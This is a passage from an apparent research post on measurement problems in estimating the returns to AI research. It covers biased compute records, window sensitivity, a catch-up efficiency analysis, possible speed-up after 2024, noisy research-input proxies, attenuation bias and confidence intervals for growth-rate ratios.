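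Whitfill also ran simulations using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. A true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data size and hidden quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was -0.5. The exact estimates depend on an assumption about how much developers differ.

Whitfill suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and reduce r to about 0.1. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and accepts that the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their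 data.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In Whitfill's equations, the selection that shrinks the exponent ninefold also changes the estimated time trend, so the measured rate becomes 9g + 8s. The measured rate for data was about 1.3 a year. If training data grew by more than about 17% a year, g would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms got worse. Slower growth in data is hard to believe, because training computation doubled about every six months over this period. The direct comparisons, with halving times of 12 to 17 months, also point to faster progress than a 6-year halving time. Selection could still easily change whether r is above or below 1, since that requires a much smaller error.

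### Errors in recorded training computation

The 2024 study used model and data sizes that were mostly public. Since then, leading companies have kept most such details secret, so newer studies often rely on outside estimates of training computation. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training computation too sparse to establish a trend.

Companies have begun to publish more about performance. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. But the faster improvement could come from better algorithms, larger training runs or both, so the rate of efficiency gains can't be calculated without knowing how much computation was used to train each model.

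Anthropic provided some of the missing information in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the limit also covers post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Earlier, in March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a writer's correction, which said Anthropic had told the writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model.

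Overestimating a model's computation makes its algorithms look less efficient than they are. The effect on the growth rate depends on whether the overestimate changes over time. If the recorded computation is m times the true amount, and the exchange rate between computation and performance comes from other data, then

measured g_A = true g_A - d(ln m)/dt

Overestimating every model's computation by the same factor does not affect measured efficiency growth. If estimates were accurate for 2023 models but three times too high for 2026 models, measured efficiency growth would be too low by (ln 3)/3, or 0.37 a year. With inputs growing threefold a year, r would be too low by 0.33. The threefold error is only an illustration, because Anthropic gave an upper limit rather than the computation for each model. However, secrecy has increased, so errors are likely to be larger for recent models, and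 studies that include them would then underestimate progress. This does not affect the 8-month halving time, which uses data up to 2023.

Random errors in recorded computation have the opposite effect when a study estimates the exchange rate from the same data. They weaken the apparent link between computation and performance, an effect called attenuation bias, and the study then attributes the unexplained improvement to algorithms. Suppose efficiency truly grows at 1.0 a year, computation doubles every six months, and a tenth of the recorded variation in computation at a given date is error. The measured rate would be 1.27, and r would rise from 0.91 to 1.15.

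Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also makes progress look too fast, because researchers usually count only the smaller model's computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its computation. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold was possible only because the larger model already existed. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, but companies do not always disclose distillation.

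## How start dates, end dates and single models change the measured rate

The interval of 2 to 22 months for the language model halving time accounts for a different choice of models from 2012 to 2023, but not for window sensitivity. Window sensitivity is the change in a measured rate when the first or last date moves while the method and the type of data stay the same. Adding more models from the same period reduces sampling error but may not remove window sensitivity, because progress may really have been faster in some years than in others.

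Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on the transformer and older designs show how much a start date can matter. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the researchers, the experiments imply a 155-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58-fold a year, for models using about 10^18 operations. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the implied gain is only 2.85-fold, or 1.30-fold a year, because that window leaves out the switch to the transformer. With research input growing threefold a year, r would be 0.42 for the long window and 0.24 for the short one.

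### Endpoints and fitted lines

The simplest growth rate uses only the first and last values of efficiency, A_0 and A_T, measured T years apart:

g = ln(A_T/A_0)/T

The measured growth rate depends only on the start and end values, A_0 and A_T. If the ratio A_T/A_0 is wrong by a factor of m, the growth rate is wrong by (ln m)/T.

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The table shows the yearly rate after small changes to the inputs, again with research input growing threefold a year.

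| Case | Total gain | Years | Yearly factor | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 700-fold | 7 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| True 2019 time was half as long | 350-fold | 7 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| True 2026 time was half as long | 1,400-fold | 7 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Count both 2019 and 2026 as full years | 700-fold | 8 | 2.3 | 0.75 |

A twofold error moves r by only 0.09 because the window is seven years long. Over two years at the same pace, it would move r by 0.32 in either direction, to between 0.54 and 1.17. Larger errors are plausible for 2019, since OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* allows for a factor of four in some of its own 2019 inputs. Over seven years, a fourfold error could put r anywhere from 0.67 to 1.03.

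The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), made a similar comparison using cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, for about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, but part of the fall came from better hardware. The price of an operation dropped roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Removing that drop leaves a 60-fold gain, or 1.8-fold a year, and lowers r from 0.83 to 0.53.

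Fitting a line to all the data makes the result less dependent on two values, but the earliest and latest points still count most. If y_i is the logarithm of efficiency at date t_i, and t_mean is the average date, the slope is

g = sum of (t_i - t_mean) y_i / sum of (t_i - t_mean)^2

Each point's influence on the fitted slope is proportional to its distance from the average date. With one observation a year from 2019 to 2026, doubling the last efficiency value raises the slope by 0.058, while doubling the 2022 or 2023 value changes it by 0.008. With three evenly spaced observations, the middle one has no influence, so the fitted slope equals the rate calculated from the two endpoints.

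### The catch-up analysis of December 2025

Scher's twentyfold estimate from the previous section comes from a December 2025 study of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that an earlier model has reached. Catch-up progress includes gains from distillation and other help from existing models, so it can be faster than progress at the frontier. The estimate is therefore a doubtful input for r, but the study shows how much a few models can affect a trend.

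Scher used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training computation than any model before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their computation over time. The main analysis averaged nine of these slopes using subjective weights, which gave a fall in training computation of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60-fold. The median slope gave 16-fold.

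One threshold accounts for much of the difference. At 45 points, the computation needed fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released between February and September 2025. Leaving out that threshold lowers the weighted average to 1.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 25-fold. The first of these models was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less. Scher accepted that algorithms had not improved that much in a week.

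A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the results, because their developers had used large amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 1.64 orders of magnitude, or 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still thought the fall in the average was large for two data points and suspected that Grok 3 alone had caused it.

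More broadly, the commenter objected that the results covered a huge range and depended on choices that should not matter much. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but pointed out that even the low estimates were mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed. The table shows how the results changed with the choice of data. The row without the 45-point threshold is a recalculation from the published slopes.

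| Data used | Weighted average, yearly factor | Median, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 57 | 16 |
| Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B | 44 | 16 |
| Without the 45-point threshold | 25 | 16 |
| Only models from July 2024 onward | 71 | 17 |
| Only the most reliable computation estimates | 47 | 13 |
| All computation estimates | 55 | 70 |

The median barely changes until the analysis includes the least reliable computation estimates. Four high thresholds then have slopes of more than 100 million-fold a year, because their series last less than three months. Scher gave those thresholds no weight in the average, but they still count in the median. In one such case, Epoch AI explains, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. Extending that pace to a full year gives 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

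The method also tends to exaggerate progress when computation estimates are noisy. It keeps the model with the lowest recorded computation at each step, so a model whose computation is underestimated can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, partly because of errors involving two small models. The analysis also omits OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier, because Scher had no reliable estimate of its computation. If o1 used less than Grok 3, including it would make the measured decline at that threshold less steep.

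Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried a similar method and had little confidence in it. They grouped models into overlapping bands of capability and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Moving one band up by a third of its width cut the result from 300-fold to tenfold.

Scher and the commenter made similar forecasts despite their disagreement. Scher expected the computation needed to match a leading efficient model of September 2025 to fall 20-fold within a year, in line with his overall estimate. The commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold, with an 80% interval from about fourfold to 63-fold.

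### Whether progress sped up after 2023

If efficiency gains sped up after 2023, the 8-month halving time is out of date. The best evidence for a speed-up comes from capability scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted two connected lines to their scores, with the bend at the date that gave the best fit.

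The best-fitting date for the change in slope was April 2024. Record scores rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for this ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines beat a single line in about 80% or 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra parameters. The researchers did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would also look like two lines if there were few points.

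The line before the bend relies heavily on some of the least certain scores in this comparison. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110, whereas the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, spans only 7 points. Scher has even less early data. GPT-4, from March 2023, is the first model in his series for four different thresholds because earlier models lack either a score or a computation estimate, so his method cannot show how fast catch-up progress was before 2023.

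Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how often fitting two lines to the data finds a speed-up that never happened. They generated artificial data with a constant rate of progress and counted a speed-up whenever the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. This happened in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. In the real data they found a 1.95-fold speed-up starting in April 2024, just below their threshold. A measured speed-up of this size is therefore weak evidence on its own that progress accelerated.

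Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. On those three, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three positive results came mainly from mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. A real speed-up in those fields is likely, but its size and breadth are uncertain.

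Its size matters greatly for r, because capability also depends on training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that record capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. With their conversion factor of 0.168 between capability and the logarithm of computation, and with computation growing fourfold a year throughout, efficiency growth would be

before: 0.352/0.168 - ln 4 = 0.71 a year

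after: 0.689/0.168 - ln 4 = 2.7 a year

A doubling in the pace of capability gains would then nearly quadruple the rate of efficiency growth, from about 2-fold a year to 15-fold. With research input growing threefold a year, the growth-rate ratio would rise from 0.65 to 2.5. This calculation assumes that computation kept growing at the same rate and remained equally useful. It also treats any one-time jump from the arrival of reasoning models as part of a lasting trend.

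If the last score in a series is too high by chance, it can look just like a real speed-up. Suppose eight models appear at equal intervals over two years and their true capability rises by 13.6 points a year. If the last score is 5 points too high, a line fitted to all eight scores rises by 15.1 points a year, but a line fitted to only the last three rises by 22.4, more than 60% above the true rate.

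Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a high last point of this kind. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic had caught up after lagging on the index, made an unusually large one-time increase in training computation, or begun to speed up its research with AI, but doubted the last explanation. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. That trend came from eight models. The return to trend is also ambiguous, since Opus 4.7 might have stayed on the trend only because Anthropic distilled the model from Mythos Preview.

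### Efficiency and research input from different years

A changing pace does more damage when the two growth rates in r come from different periods. Suppose that r is 1.2 throughout, and that efficiency and research input both grow faster in the later period:

| | Research input growth | Efficiency growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Later period | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

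Dividing earlier efficiency growth by later input growth gives 0.65, while dividing later efficiency growth by earlier input growth gives 2.2. Both series are accurate in this example, so better measurement would not correct either result.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r may be too low because their efficiency data are older than their staff data. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that replacing a threefold yearly efficiency gain with his tenfold estimate should raise published values of r several-fold. If r is calculated as a ratio of growth rates, it would rise by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho also notes that progress may have sped up recently. If so, dividing the tenfold rate by the growth in author numbers over 2012–2022 would make r too high.

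### Checking the choice of window

Researchers can calculate the rate over rolling windows, such as 2012–2016 and then 2013–2017. This shows whether the pace changed, but shorter windows are noisier. With evenly spaced models, the standard error of a slope is proportional to T^(-3/2), where T is the window's length, so halving the window multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. Neighboring windows also share most of their data, so their estimates tend to agree even when both are wrong.

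Epoch AI also tested each curve's forecasts. It fitted the curve to data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added an observation and repeated the test. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first test used data up to June 2024, after the estimated bend. The tests could therefore compare forecasts of recent progress, but not show whether anyone would have predicted the bend.

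Leave-one-out estimates repeat the calculation with a different model removed each time. When the data contain only record-setting models, the researcher must also identify the records again, because removing one model may make another a record. Scher did this for each threshold. At 15 points, the slope stayed between 0.90 and 1.10 orders of magnitude a year. At 10 points, where only three models determined the trend, it ranged from 0.06 to 7.0, or from 1.15-fold to 10 million-fold a year. Scher concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the rapid rates, since most slopes stayed high whichever model he removed.

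Removing one model at a time cannot reveal an error that many models share, such as a general overestimate of computation for recent Claude models. Epoch AI partly addressed this by also removing blocks covering a tenth of the data. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Researchers can also report r for every defensible pair of start and end dates, using the same dates for efficiency and research input. Before seeing the results, they should set rules for which windows are defensible, such as a minimum length and a minimum number of models. Otherwise, they may favor windows that support a preferred answer. AI companies' staff and computation records span only about three years, so there are few windows to compare.

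## Noise in measures of research effort

Even if efficiency were measured perfectly, r would be uncertain because the growth of research input is also uncertain. If efficiency triples, yearly staff growth of two- to threefold puts r between 1.6 and 1.0. Published staff growth figures for individual companies span a wider range than two- to threefold.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* compares staff numbers from Epoch AI's database, which draws on company disclosures and press reports, with numbers from market research firms, which do not publish their methods. The table shows the growth rates from each kind of source and the r that each rate would imply if efficiency tripled every year.

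| Company | Source of headcount | Yearly staff growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Epoch AI | 1.7-fold | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | Market research | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | Epoch AI | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Market research | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Market research | 1.4-fold | 3.3 |

The last column does not estimate r for each company, because companies borrow from one another and the threefold gain describes the whole field. But switching to another source of headcounts changes r by 0.3 to 0.5 for the same company. The market research figures grow faster than Epoch AI's for OpenAI and more slowly for Anthropic, so neither source consistently shows faster growth. The post does not explain why the sources differ, although Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher figures for that company.

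An error in measuring research input can affect more than one estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates separate returns for efficiency, which lets the same chips do more research, and for capability, which lets AI take over more kinds of research task. In this model, both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both are calculated by dividing by the growth of research input. If that growth were 10% higher, they would fall to 0.97 and 3.14, and the condition would fail. However, research input contributes less uncertainty than efficiency growth in Tadepalli's simulations, where learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning everything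 else.

### What each proxy misses

A count of unique authors gives someone who wrote one paper in passing the same weight as someone who worked on the subject all year. The count also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the field. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Chan and colleagues note that drawing the boundary in the wrong place distorts the estimate of r unless the people wrongly left out or included grow in number at the same rate as the rest.

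Some fields have no sensible boundary. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whom Erdil and colleagues quote, gave up on studying the falling price of light because they did not know how to build a series that covered all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Research also spills over between areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that language models took largely from computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it.

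Counting papers gives more weight to productive researchers, but the amount of research effort a paper represents is changing. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) distinguishes between AI tools raising submissions by changing how people do research and by changing how they prepare manuscripts. If the extra papers come only from faster writing, research input appears to grow faster than it really does, which lowers the estimate of r. A raw count cannot separate these papers from those that reflect a real increase in input because AI systems did some of the research. Archive listings also count a paper more than once if it is listed under several subjects.

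Company headcounts include many people who do no research. In *AI companies*, Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, whatever their job. According to Epoch AI, sales and related work is now the largest category of job openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, although openings reflect planned hiring rather than current staff. Headcount growth also varies greatly from year to year. In 2023, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees since January and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February.

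Spending can grow at a very different rate from staff. Anthropic's spending on computation is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Spending data also need to be adjusted for prices, and Erdil and colleagues describe how crude this adjustment can be, even for the US economy. Bloom and his co-authors divided investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of male college graduates, although a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. Large increases in spending may also bring in researchers less productive than those already employed.

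Counts of experiments are the most direct measure of research activity. Erdil and colleagues measured effort on the chess program Stockfish by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform for testing proposed changes to it. This number is precise, but it counts a test of a trivial change the same as a test of a new design, and it leaves out the time people spend thinking of what to test. No comparable public count exists for AI companies.

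### How random error shrinks an estimate

With enough observations, a researcher can estimate lambda and beta by regression instead of dividing two growth rates. Random error in research input then causes attenuation bias. To see why, set beta aside and suppose that

y = c + lambda x + e

Here y is the logarithm of the growth rate of efficiency, x is the logarithm of true research input, c is a constant and e is everything else that affects progress. The researcher sees only z = x + u, where u is a random error unrelated to x and e. The fitted slope is the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z. Since u has no connection with y, the covariance is lambda var(x), just as it would be without the error. But the variance of z is var(x) + var(u), so

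estimated lambda = lambda var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)) = kappa lambda

Kappa is the reliability ratio, the share of measured variation that is real. *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study in epidemiology, gives the same formula. On a graph, the errors scatter the points sideways without changing their heights, which flattens the fitted line.

Suppose true log input has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a typical count is off by about 15%. Then kappa is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0225), or 0.64, and a true lambda of 0.8 appears as 0.51. A longer series with the same standard deviations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 0.51 instead of 0.8.

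Severe attenuation can make research appear to have no effect. Erdil and colleagues therefore suggest that any proxy should at least allow the data to reject the hypothesis that lambda is zero. The Fishtest count passed this test (p = 0.004), but the standard series for US researchers did not (p = 0.13 against US productivity). A poor proxy or too little independent variation in the data could produce that failure even if research does have an effect.

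### Why removing trends makes attenuation worse

Measurement error has little effect on kappa when research input has a strong trend. If log input rises by 0.7 a year for ten years, the trend alone gives the yearly values a standard deviation of about 2.0. A measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.15 is small by comparison, and kappa is above 0.99. But two rising series can appear related when they are not, so researchers often remove the trends first. If the true values vary around their trend with a standard deviation of 0.2, removing the trend lowers kappa to 0.64.

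Taking yearly differences usually lowers the reliability ratio further. A field with unusually many researchers one year tends to have unusually many the next, so subtraction cancels much of the real variation but leaves two independent errors in each difference. If the true deviations have a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, the variance of the real changes is 2 × 0.04 × (1 - 0.7) = 0.024, and the variance of the errors is 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045. The reliability ratio falls to 0.35, and a true lambda of 0.8 appears as 0.28.

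Taking differences completely removes lasting errors, such as when a database misses the same fifth of authors every year. Differencing therefore helps only if the errors last longer than the real fluctuations, and nobody has measured whether they do for AI research input.

### When both exponents come from the same regression

To estimate r, the regression must include efficiency as well as input. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives

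ln g_A = ln theta - beta ln A + lambda ln I + e

Erdil and colleagues derive a version of this equation that uses the average growth rate and average input over each period. If efficiency is measured accurately, the effect of noisy input follows in three steps.

1. Let delta be the slope of log I on log A, so that knowing A gives a prediction of delta ln A for log input, apart from a constant.
2. The best guess of true log input combines the measured value, with weight kappa, and this prediction, with weight 1 - kappa. Here kappa is the real share of the variation in measured input that A does not predict.
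3. Putting the guess into the equation and collecting terms gives the two estimated exponents:

lambda-hat = kappa lambda

beta-hat = beta - lambda (1 - kappa) delta

A helps to predict the error in the proxy for research input, so the estimated effect of A includes some of the effect of input. Because more input speeds up progress, this makes diminishing returns look weaker than they are.

Under balanced growth, input grows beta/lambda times as fast as efficiency, so delta equals beta/lambda and the second formula becomes beta-hat = kappa beta. Both exponents shrink by the same factor, which leaves r unchanged. But the gap between them also shrinks, so the predicted acceleration is slower. With exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 from the 17-month example and a kappa of 0.64, the estimates would be 0.90 and 0.65. Each doubling would then appear to take 84% as long as the last, when the true figure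 is 76%.

Away from balanced growth, the estimate of r is

r-hat = kappa r / (1 - (1 - kappa) delta r)

If the true r is 1, delta is 0.7 and kappa is 0.64, the estimate is 0.64/0.748, or about 0.86. The table shows other combinations of delta and kappa for the same true r.

| kappa | delta = 0.7 | delta = 1.0 | delta = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
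| 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

When efficiency gains are slowing down, as in the column for 0.7, noise makes r too low. When they are speeding up, it makes r too high. Rearranging the formula gives

1/r = kappa/r-hat + (1 - kappa) delta

Over a long period, delta is close to input growth divided by efficiency growth, which is the inverse of the growth-rate ratio. The true r therefore lies between the regression estimate and the growth-rate ratio, and is closer to the ratio when the proxy is worse.

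This matters for the chess program, which has the best data of any software field that Erdil and colleagues studied. They estimated lambda at 0.39 and beta at 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so delta is roughly 0.42. If the formula holds approximately for their more elaborate method, the true r would be above 1 whenever kappa was below about 0.73. The test count is accurate, but it is unclear how closely it tracks the effort that improved the program.

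### Noise in efficiency on both sides of the equation

Random error in the outcome of a regression normally adds variance without bias. Efficiency is an exception because its level, A, is on the right side of the equation and growth in A is on the left. If the measured level is too high at the start of a period, measured growth over that period is too low, which biases the estimate toward diminishing returns.

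Suppose that the fluctuations in efficiency and research input are unrelated once the researcher has removed their trends. Let kappa_A be the reliability ratio for log efficiency, and let G be the typical rise in log efficiency between readings. For small errors that are independent from one reading to the next,

beta-hat = kappa_A beta + (1 - kappa_A)/G

The first term is ordinary attenuation, which lowers the estimate of beta. The second comes from the error on the left-hand side and is larger when readings are closer together. Together they raise the estimate whenever beta is below 1/G.

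In the next table, lambda and beta are both 0.8, so the true r is 1. Efficiency grows at 1.0 a year. Its logarithm has a true spread of 0.3 and an error spread of 0.1, which makes kappa_A 0.9.

| Time between readings | G | Estimated beta | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

Splitting the same history into shorter periods gives more observations but makes the bias worse. With readings every three months, measured efficiency would also fall in about 4% of periods, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Leaving those periods out would remove the ones whose errors lower measured growth the most. Errors in measuring AI efficiency are probably larger than in this example, since an error of 0.1 means misjudging a model's efficiency by only 10%.

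If efficiency and input still rise and fall together, the noise also changes lambda. The estimate of r then moves towards the slope of log A on log I, which can be higher or lower than the true value. The downward bias in the table is therefore most likely when the fluctuations in the two series are only weakly related.

### Errors that do not shrink the slope

Random error in a proxy does not always cause attenuation. In classical error, the kind discussed so far, measured values scatter around the true ones, whereas in Berkson error the true values scatter around the recorded ones. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of the radioactive gas radon in which people without individual measurements were assigned the average for their area. If the averages are exact and people's exposure varies equally within each area, using them leaves the slope unbiased but less precise.

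Filling gaps in a company's staff record from a trend line can also introduce error. Such gaps are common for OpenAI and Anthropic because, as Epoch AI notes, reports of their staff numbers are infrequent. If the trend is right, the true values scatter around it, and filling the gaps from it causes little bias. But if the trend is drawn from two unreliable reports, the errors in those reports carry over into every filled-in value.

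A proxy that grows at the wrong rate is a more serious problem, because it biases r even under balanced growth. If the proxy grows 1.2 times as fast as true research input, the estimate of r from the ratio of growth rates is 17% too low. A regression has the same bias, because it underestimates lambda but not beta. Another twenty years of data would not remove the bias if the mismatch continued.

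Headcounts can easily mismeasure the growth of research effort. If a company's staff doubles each year while the share of researchers falls from 60% to 40% over three years, total staff grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year, but the number of researchers grows at only 0.56. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 when calculated from total staff and 2.0 when calculated from researchers.

National statistics have the same weakness. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measured labor by the number of people in relevant US occupations, and computation by the country's total stock of computing equipment. They assumed that AI used a constant share of that stock, but they also gave evidence against this. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If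 AI's share of the stock also rose sixfold over those 12 years, their series understates growth in AI computation by (ln 6)/12, or 0.15 a year. Growth in combined research input is then understated by 0.03 a year with their weight of 0.2 on computation, and by 0.10 with the weight of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI.

The newest omission from measures of research effort is the computation used to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in this computation over six months, which Cunningham and colleagues left out of their estimate. The effect of including it depends on its share of research spending. If that share went from 0.05% to 5%, it would add only about 0.05 to the logarithm of research input in those six months, or 0.1 a year, and their r would fall from 1.00 to 0.92.

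### Corrections and the data they need

A second proxy can remove attenuation if its errors are independent of the first one's. The researcher uses it as an instrument, a variable that isolates the real part of the variation:

lambda = cov(z2, y) / cov(z2, z1)

If the proxies z1 and z2 have only true research input in common, their errors drop out of both covariances in a large sample. In the earlier example, this would recover the true value of 0.8. Press reports and market research don't meet this condition, because both count salespeople as well as researchers. Author counts and paper counts can also share errors, because they rely on the same database and subject labels. If half of the error variance is common to both proxies, the corrected estimate is 0.62, which is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.51 but still too low.

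Instruments also make estimates noisier, which is a particular problem in a short series. Erdil and colleagues raise a different problem, that people may put more effort into a field because it looks promising. A second proxy would not solve this, because both proxies would rise together. An instrument for this problem has to affect progress only through research input, and they found none with enough data and a convincing justification.

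Reverse regression gives limits on lambda without a second proxy. Regressing growth on measured input gives kappa lambda, which is too low. Regressing measured input on growth and inverting the slope gives a value that is too high, because this treats all the scatter as error in input. In the example, if other influences on log growth have a spread of 0.2, the limits are 0.51 and 2.05. Even if beta were exactly 1, r could be anywhere in that range. The limits also ignore sampling error and require errors in growth to be unrelated to errors in the other variables. That condition fails when noisy efficiency readings appear on both sides of the regression.

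In simulation-extrapolation, the researcher adds artificial noise to the proxy, records how the estimate falls, and extends the curve back to approximate the estimate without measurement error. In the example, the estimate falls from 0.51 to 0.38 when the error variance doubles and to 0.30 when it triples. Extending a quadratic curve through these three values gives 0.70, which removes about two thirds of the bias.

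An alternative, regression calibration, divides the estimate by kappa in the simplest case. Both methods can work without a more accurate measurement to check against, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains, but the researcher must then assume the size of the error. The result can depend heavily on that assumption:

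| Assumed error spread | Implied kappa | Corrected lambda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.42 |

With beta at 1, r would be above the threshold under some of these assumptions and below it under others. Unless the error can be measured, the methods are more useful for showing how fragile an estimate is than for correcting it.

These corrections cannot yet be applied to most AI fields, because each has only one average growth rate of efficiency and so there is no year-by-year regression to attenuate. The main danger is a proxy for research effort that grows at the wrong rate. Nutrition researchers face a similar problem when people consistently misreport what they eat. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that repeating a questionnaire can help with random error, but systematic error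 requires a separate reference measure for at least some of the people. For AI research, the natural reference would be company records of how much staff time and computation went into improving algorithms, even if they covered only a few years.

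## Confidence intervals for a ratio of two growth rates

Even if company records removed every systematic error from both series, the two growth rates would still contain random error. This error carries over to r, which is calculated as g_A/g_I under balanced growth and as lambda/beta when there are enough data to fit the Jones law. Both calculations divide by an uncertain number, and Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the usual methods for calculating confidence intervals can fail when the denominator might be close to zero.

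### How a noisy denominator skews the estimate

Suppose efficiency grows at exactly 1.0 a year and research input at 0.8, so r is 1.25. If measured input growth is 0.2 too low, the estimate of r is 1.67, and if it is 0.2 too high, the estimate is 1.00. The first error adds 0.42 and the second subtracts only 0.25, so the two estimates average 1.33.

To find the size of this skew in general, write the measured growth rate as g-hat = g + e, where e is a random error with an average of zero and a standard error of s. Expanding the inverse gives

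1/g-hat = (1/g)(1 - e/g + e^2/g^2 - ...)

On average e is zero and e^2 is s^2, so for small errors

E[1/g-hat] = (1/g)(1 + s^2/g^2)

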